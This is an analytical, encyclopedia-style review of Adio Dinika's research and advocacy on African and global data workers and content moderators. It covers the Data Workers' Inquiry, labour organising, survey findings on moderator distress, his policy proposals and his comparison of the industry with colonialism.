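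Verification is a bigger weakness, because none of the four steps includes comparing workers' accounts with company records or asking the employer to respond. Outsiders can't easily do this themselves when the workers are anonymous. The organisers do meet regularly with community researchers to keep the work rigorous, and the legal review gives everyone a reason to be careful with accusations. Some of the weakness is unavoidable, because contacting the employer could expose the people the project has promised to protect. Checking payslips, contracts and screenshots privately would carry less risk.

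The project team also campaigns for the workers whose research it supports. Dinika said in the launch press release that he hoped the project would be "a catalyst for change". The team argues that choosing a research method is always a political commitment, and says that it states its own openly. This helps readers judge the work, but a team that selects workers who organise and aims to help them do so is unlikely to look hard for evidence that weakens their case. A contented worker would have little reason to take part and would not meet the entry requirement.

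One community researcher, however, supported neoliberal economic policies and criticised socialism, which led the team to ask whether it had wrongly assumed that workers would share its politics. The paper leaves that question open.

It also discusses the problems of editing. Ranta found it hard to turn her interviews into a single narrative, so the organisers helped her structure the zine and, with her agreement, hired a copyeditor. Miceli writes that every edit she suggested felt like "a small betrayal". The authors accept that such help can weaken a worker's own voice and say their method cannot remove this problem. Some academics instead asked what the organisers had contributed if the workers were the sole authors.

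The paper acknowledges that, despite equal hourly pay, the researchers were relatively privileged and taking part burdened some workers far more than others. Going back over painful experiences harmed some of the community researchers, and Miceli regrets not bringing in a trauma therapist sooner. According to *The Data Workers' Inquiry* (2024), a notice from the International Network on Digital Labor (INDL), Dinika joined Miceli, Wagner, Kauffman and two of the community researchers in October 2024 on a panel in Santiago, Chile, whose subjects included the limits of the approach.

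### Political work and the Data Labelers Association

Several community researchers took their demands to the European Parliament. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan data worker living in Colombia, testified there using a statement she had written with her peers. Miceli read out a letter from the moderators in Germany. Under *Papers and Reports*, the Data Workers' Inquiry also lists a report that used the workers' findings to assess the draft ILO convention on platform work and suggest stronger protections before the vote.

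It is harder to tell which organising efforts DWI helped bring about. Miceli writes that the team stood by the Telus moderators when they founded a works council, an elected body that represents employees within a German company. According to the 2025 paper, the moderators already had one when they joined the project. The team may have known and supported them earlier, but in that case the works council did not result from their inquiry.

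The Data Labelers Association in Kenya is better documented. In *Organizing Across Borders* (2025), Kinyua traces its formal beginnings to an August 2024 workshop in Nairobi, where Kenyan data workers met moderators from Essen, Germany. The Essen moderators had won screen breaks and special glasses to reduce eye strain. Kinyua and her colleagues, who had already been sharing complaints about low pay and lack of recognition, decided they needed a legally recognised organisation to win similar improvements.

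Siasa Place, a Kenyan civic organisation, gave them guidance and introduced them to people working on labour policy. German supporters put them in touch with the DWI team, whose members joined their regular meetings before the launch on 13 February 2025. The team helped plan and publicise the event and provided the online infrastructure. DAIR, the AI Now Institute and Turkopticon, a group that works to improve conditions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, gave money.

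Kinyua credits the DWI team as a whole. Dinika appears in two of her photographs, one of an online meeting with Miceli and Kauffman and one with the association's leaders. The photographs show that he had direct contact with the association, but Kinyua doesn't say which parts of the work he did. She says workers built the association from below, and Miceli likewise writes that the workers decided to create it and then asked for support.

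Four months after the launch, Kinyua wrote that the founders had underestimated how much money and sustained support they would need, and that visibility did not automatically bring structural change. The association had joined a campaign against a Kenyan business bill that its members feared would make it easier for outsourcing firms and platforms to exploit workers. In March 2026, Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* still described Kenyan workers as the underpaid labour behind AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots.

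In October 2026 the association and Planetary AI, a project in Edinburgh, launched guidelines for academics and journalists. The association wrote them in response to repeated harm that data workers had suffered while taking part in research and media investigations, according to ISOC LIVE's *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026). The notice doesn't identify the investigations that caused the harm. Miceli spoke at the launch, and Kinyua moderated.

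### Data Workers United

In late November 2026 more than 100 people attended the online launch of Data Workers United, a global network for data workers, researchers and activists. DAIR set it up with data workers from several countries and Superrr, a Berlin organisation that had also helped bring the German and Kenyan workers together. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports that over the next two years the network plans to offer training, connect workers and support them in labour disputes. It hopes to hold a global congress in autumn 2027. The Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest, part of the philanthropic network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, funds Data Workers United.

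At the launch, a worker from the United States complained that people assume data workers are poorly educated, when many have degrees. Another participant asked how to organise where no community of data workers exists yet. A colleague from Venezuela advised them to start by talking to others and gathering information. Dachwitz quotes Miceli on the network's aims but does not mention Dinika, so it is unclear whether he helped set it up.

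## Research on content moderators and public arguments about AI labour

The Data Workers' Inquiry collected moderators' own accounts of distress but did not measure it. Dinika and eight co-authors did, surveying 134 current and former moderators in Africa and interviewing 15 of them (Abdelkadir, Yang et al., 2026). *Beyond Content Exposure* was published at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Nuredin Ali Abdelkadir, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota and DAIR, conducted the interviews. Miceli was also a co-author, and the team included former moderators, one of whom is also a clinical psychologist. The paper doesn't specify what Dinika contributed.

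### Distress among African moderators

Members of online moderators' groups helped distribute the survey in East, West and North Africa, and people from 12 countries responded. All but seven respondents had moderated for TikTok or Meta. The researchers did not recruit current Meta moderators, because journalists had recently revealed the company's secret new site and workers there might have come under scrutiny for taking part.

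The researchers measured distress with CORE-10, a set of ten questions about the past week. Respondents rate each from 0 to 4, and a total above 20 indicates moderate-to-severe distress. The typical score in the general population is 9.9, according to the paper.

| Group | Respondents | Average distress score | Moderate-to-severe or severe distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former Meta moderators | 49 | 25.9 | 78% |
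| Former TikTok moderators | 34 | 21.1 | 47% |
| Current TikTok moderators | 44 | 17.2 | 32% |
| All respondents | 134 | 21.9 | 55% |

The paper gives 47% as the figure for TikTok moderators in general, but its breakdown shows that this is the share among former moderators. The figure for current and former moderators together is 38%. On a second questionnaire, which measures positive well-being from 7 to 35, respondents averaged 19.8, compared with 23.7 in the general population. More than a quarter said they were using drugs or medication to cope.

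Abdelkadir and colleagues also compared their respondents with 160 moderators from Asia, Europe and the Americas, whose average distress score in an earlier study was only 10.7. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier researchers recruited from a technology company's pool of moderators, whereas the African survey went out through moderators' own networks, including union groups, and 62% of respondents had left the job. Current TikTok moderators in Africa still scored 17.2, so the large number of former workers can't explain the whole gap, though differences in recruitment might explain more of it.

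Gauthier and colleagues also point out that the earlier study screened only for general distress and well-being, without the measures psychiatrists use for diagnosis. The African survey used the same two questionnaires, so it shows that many respondents were in serious distress but not how many had a particular disorder.

Former TikTok moderators scored 3.9 points higher for distress than current ones. Abdelkadir and colleagues take this as evidence of lasting harm. However, people in distress may be more likely to leave, and losing a job can itself cause distress. Former moderators who had found other work scored about 4 points lower than those who had not, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as exposure and time in the job. Current and former TikTok moderators did not differ statistically significantly in well-being, although the researchers call the difference "marginally significant".

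### Employment conditions as a cause of harm

The CHI paper's main claim is that employers make the harm worse by how they recruit, manage and support moderators. Some interviewees had applied for jobs advertised as customer service or translation and learned what the work involved only when training began. Many had moved abroad on short work permits that their employers failed to renew. A TikTok moderator in Kenya said the sight of a police officer made his heart fail, because officers who stopped him wanted money. Without a valid permit, workers also couldn't safely visit their families.

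Moderators had to keep up their "utilization rate", a measure of how much they used the system. One described refreshing an empty queue after finishing all the available videos. Another said the company blocked YouTube, so workers couldn't watch football or music videos during breaks.

All 15 interviewees found the companies' wellness programmes unhelpful. They said counsellors passed private information to managers, and some workers stopped confiding in the counsellors. A TikTok moderator calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day, but the shift had more than 200. Non-disclosure agreements and the stigma of watching sexual or violent material also made it hard to talk to family and friends.

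The interviews show how these conditions could cause harm, but the survey can't establish how much they contribute. It measured how often people saw distressing material and how long they had done the job, but not pay, targets, permit problems or breaches of confidentiality. Each step up the seven-step scale of exposure frequency went with about 0.9 points more distress. The statistics therefore support the usual explanation, that the material itself is harmful, more directly than they support the paper's new one.

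The paper's results contain one hint that the employer matters. Moderators at the outsourcing company Concentrix had well-being scores almost 5 points higher than the comparison group, though their distress was not significantly lower. This is hard to interpret, partly because, according to the methods section, the researchers had dropped the employer from the analysis.

It may not be possible to completely separate the harm caused by disturbing content from the harm caused by working conditions. A moderator who watches a killing may recover better with a break, a confidential counsellor and permission to talk to a partner. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators*, a moderator called Aman describes how an automated system flagged ambiguous posts from a conflict, which made speed and accuracy targets harder to meet and cost workers bonuses. *Behind the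 screen*, from the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), similarly lists workload, monitoring and insecure employment alongside disturbing content as risks to reviewers' mental health.

Researchers could test the claim by assessing recruits before they start and following them at several companies that handle similar material under different conditions. The case for better conditions doesn't depend on knowing exactly how much of the harm current conditions cause, because workers need valid permits and confidential counselling either way.

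### The Noema essay

Dinika had been making this argument in public before the CHI paper. In 2024 he gave a talk called "Invisible labour", about data workers in sub-Saharan Africa, at the Art Meets Radical Openness festival, and the Austrian television station dorftv put a recording online. On 11 June that year he was the guest on SOUR's podcast episode *Understanding the Human Cost of AI ft. Adio Dinika*. *The Human Cost Of Our AI-Driven Future*, published in Noema magazine on 25 September, was his fullest statement of the argument and drew on conversations with more than 20 workers in Kenya and on interviews from the Data Workers' Inquiry.

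Dinika tells the stories of three people who moderated content at Sama in Nairobi. Abrha fled the war in Tigray, Ethiopia, in 2021. Sama hired him because he spoke Tigrinya and Amharic, then had him moderate posts from the war, where he came across images of his cousin's body. Kings started as a data annotator and accepted a promotion to moderator without knowing that he would have to view child sexual abuse. Ranta's inquiry into migrant women grew out of the same workplace. She said her boss refused to move her to less disturbing material after her sister died. She also said Sama stopped paying her health insurance contributions but kept deducting them from her wages.

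Dinika argues that technology companies benefit from hiding this work. If users believe that algorithms keep their feeds clean, they worry less about safety and are less likely to hold a company responsible for its decisions. Non-disclosure agreements and migrants' fear of losing their visas help keep the work hidden. Okinyi said at the inquiry's launch that workers may not even know whom the work is for. According to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, Kenyan labellers on the Remotasks platform did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, which supplies data to large technology companies.

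Dinika overstates his case when he writes that a human makes the final call behind "almost every AI decision". Chatbots answer most questions without anyone checking the reply. One of his examples, Amazon's supposedly automated shops, is also disputed. The Information, a technology news site, reported that about 1,000 workers, mostly in India, tracked purchases in the shops. Amazon acknowledged that people reviewed videos to validate purchases but denied the number and said they did not watch shoppers live. Dinika could make his argument with the narrower claim that companies rely on people to prepare training data and handle cases that software can't.

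He also argues that companies justify present harm by promising that future AI will make moderators unnecessary, although the companies need more human labour to build it. Some moderators in the CHI study nevertheless wanted more automation. A former Meta moderator said that people shouldn't have to handle certain material and that software should remove it. Such software could spare moderators, but someone would still have to view similar material to train and check it.

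### Counselling, a trauma cap and outside inspection

Dinika wants companies to provide regular counselling in workers' own languages, with therapists trained in this kind of trauma, and to continue it after workers leave. Abdelkadir and colleagues later recommended six to twelve months of mental health cover after employment. They also proposed assessments by outside clinicians every three months, with less exposure for workers who show distress.

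Dinika proposes a "trauma cap", which he compares to the limits on radiation exposure for nuclear workers. Employers would limit how much disturbing material a person sees in a given period, and a video of extreme violence would count more towards the limit than a spam post. Workers would alternate between difficult and easier tasks, take breaks after the worst material and receive annual "trauma leave".

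A limit on accumulated exposure makes sense if repeated viewing does the damage. Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *The Silent Toll of AI Safety* describes moderation as a chronic injury rather than trauma from a single shocking event. But there is no unit for measuring exposure to disturbing content as there is for radiation. Two people may also react very differently to the same video, as Abrha's case shows. The CHI survey links more frequent exposure to more distress but does not identify a safe level. Companies could adopt simpler measures first, such as breaks and the right to switch tasks. Moderators in the CHI study similarly asked for software that sorts material by type, warns them what is coming and gives more breaks to those on the worst queues.

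Dinika also calls for an independent body of former data workers, ethicists, mental health professionals and human rights experts that would inspect workplaces without notice and impose penalties. He doesn't explain which government would give it these powers or how it would act against a company that moves abroad. He asks the public to press companies about working conditions, support those that behave well and consider boycotting others. But while contracts remain secret, users can't easily tell which companies treat moderators well.

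### Replies from companies and governments

Meta told Dinika that it required its contractors to provide round-the-clock on-site support from trained practitioners, an on-call service and private healthcare from the first day. He replied that workers' accounts suggested a significant gap between Meta's policies and their own experiences. Both statements could be true if the contractors provided the required support badly. One former Meta moderator in the CHI study said that a counsellor would only tell workers everything would be okay. Another had returned to South Africa with a Kenyan helpline number and could not afford to call it.

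Meta also said it offered technical tools to limit exposure to graphic material. A former TikTok moderator said one such tool, which greys out part of an image, didn't help because moderators needed a clear view to identify the violation and meet their accuracy target. Employers would have to change the target as well for tools like this to work.

Sama's chief executive has expressed regret over signing the moderation contract with Meta. Dinika's essay contains no reply from Sama to Ranta's allegations about insurance. The CHI study's only answer on wages is second-hand, from a TikTok moderator who recalled a company head saying that anyone unhappy with the salary could find another job.

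In September 2025 Dinika commented on workers in the United States who check the answers of Google's AI models, a group the Guardian had reported on. They earned more than data annotators in Nairobi or Bogotá but far less than the engineers who design the models. In an excerpt reproduced in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), Dinika calls AI "a pyramid scheme of human labor" and places these raters on the middle rung. He is describing a hierarchy of pay and recognition, and nothing in the excerpt suggests literal fraud.

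Google replied that its suppliers employed the raters. The Nation (2025) reported that workers at one supplier, GlobalLogic, had demanded fairer pay and more job security that April. GlobalLogic declined to comment for the story. Although the suppliers are the legal employers, Google can still influence working conditions through what it pays them and what it requires of them. Brookings notes that some companies avoid accountability because it is unclear who is responsible for working conditions. The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) calls for multinational corporations to protect data workers and answer for their well-being.

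African governments mostly defend the industry as a source of jobs. Outsourcing is a pillar of growth in Kenya's long-term development plan, and in 2024 President William Ruto announced plans to attract more firms and create a million jobs in five years. Dinika and his co-authors want labour inspections, prompt work permits, and minimum standards for pay and mental health, but they don't ask governments to turn the firms away.

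A country that enforces such rules may lose the jobs. On 20 September 2024 a Kenyan court ruled that moderators could sue Meta there over their dismissal and alleged poor conditions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that, after workers brought lawsuits in Kenya, Meta moved its African moderation to Ghana, where conditions were even worse. This doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the move, but other governments could easily conclude that they did. If several countries adopted the same rules, companies would find it harder to avoid them by moving.

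### The comparison with colonialism

Dinika first compared the ownership of cables and data to colonialism, then extended the comparison to the control of labour in his thesis research. In July 2025 he applied it to surveillance in an interview with the Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government. The blog Prophecy Update (2025) reposted part of the story. He defines "surveillance colonialism" as foreign powers taking data and labour from Africans to build AI systems that are then used to police and repress them. He also describes "digital sweatshops" in Nairobi, Accra and Gulu, Uganda, where workers earn as little as $1.50 an hour.

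The story is unreliable on his research. It names him as sole head of the Data Workers' Inquiry, which he co-leads, and says the project investigated incidents in Ethiopia, Rwanda and Zimbabwe, none of which is on the project's own list of countries. In another part of the story, reposted by Awesome Capital (2025), Dinika alleges that the Kenyan government combined intercepted phone data with facial recognition and Chinese-supplied cameras to track protesters. He links this to the enforced disappearance of 82 people. Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile network, denies cooperating with the authorities.

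Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't fit his definition well, because the government doing the policing was Kenyan. The supplier's nationality also doesn't determine how a country will use the technology. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC, 2026) points out that South Africa, a democracy, uses facial recognition from Huawei and cameras from Hikvision, another Chinese company. It adds that the rivalry between China and the United States "does not map cleanly onto territory or ideology" in Africa.

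The comparison with colonialism works better for labour, where it rests on the economic dependence that Dinika described in his thesis research. Salami (2024) likewise sees a resemblance between the colonial powers' control of African land and labour and newer forms of domination in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development*. The comparison also explains why higher wages wouldn't satisfy Dinika, who wants workers and African countries to have a say in how companies build and use AI.

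But colonial governments ruled by force, while African governments today invite outsourcing companies in and workers apply for the jobs. Their options may be poor, especially if recruiters mislead them or they can't afford to go home, but they can still resign, sue and organise. Companies also hire migrants for this work in Germany and raters in the United States, so low status in the industry isn't limited to former colonies. Some of the benefits stay in Africa. Sama moderated posts for African markets, and Abrha's work could protect other Tigrinya speakers from hate speech.

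Other scholars dispute the comparison more broadly. Gehl Sampath and Tregenna's volume, which contains Dinika's 2022 chapter, also includes one in which Jacquelene Mwangi contests narratives of digital colonialism and considers how they frame the debate. Dinika's evidence supports a claim of economic dependence more strongly than one of colonial rule, and economic dependence is enough to justify most of the changes he wants.

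### Worker-led and pan-African AI governance

According to Mila's *AI Policy Fellowship Publications*, Dinika's fellowship project was titled "Governing AI From Below: Worker-Centred Frameworks for Global Algorithmic Safety and Accountability", and his advisers were Ulrich Aivodji and Matt Kusner. During the fellowship, he co-hosted a roundtable in Bremen for data workers, researchers, policymakers and experts on technical standards. Digital Constitutionalism describes the roundtable's purpose as exploring how "frontline knowledge" could shape AI governance.

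Mila doesn't define "safety" in the project title. Given Dinika's other work, it probably means protecting the people who build AI systems or have to work under them. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Darling, I don't have a dream job. I don't dream of labour* similarly describes AI safety as an "embodied experience of labour". Another fellow in his cohort studied safety in a different sense, looking at deception and misaligned goals in AI agents. None of Dinika's listed publications deals with AI alignment or catastrophic risk, and the project title alone doesn't show that he has a view on either.

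Mila's collection of work from the fellowship includes publications by five other fellows but none by Dinika, and ZeMKI doesn't list any from the project. It is therefore unclear what powers he would give workers, such as a vote on standards or the right to stop unsafe work, or how he would choose their representatives.

His current project at ZeMKI, "Fostering Digital Pan-Africanism in AI Governance through Evidence and Action", covers AI governance, digital sovereignty and democratic cooperation between African countries. It follows from his 2022 proposal that countries should negotiate with technology companies as a bloc. The four-year project is still at an early stage, and ZeMKI lists no publications from it yet.

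Regional cooperation could help with the problem of companies moving between countries if governments agree on labour standards and enforce them. Digital sovereignty is a less certain remedy. Jani (2026), in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, draws on research in Kenya to argue that it can sometimes deepen dependence. The Senegalese data centre that Dinika discussed in 2022 might do this, since it would leave the country in debt to China and reliant on Huawei.
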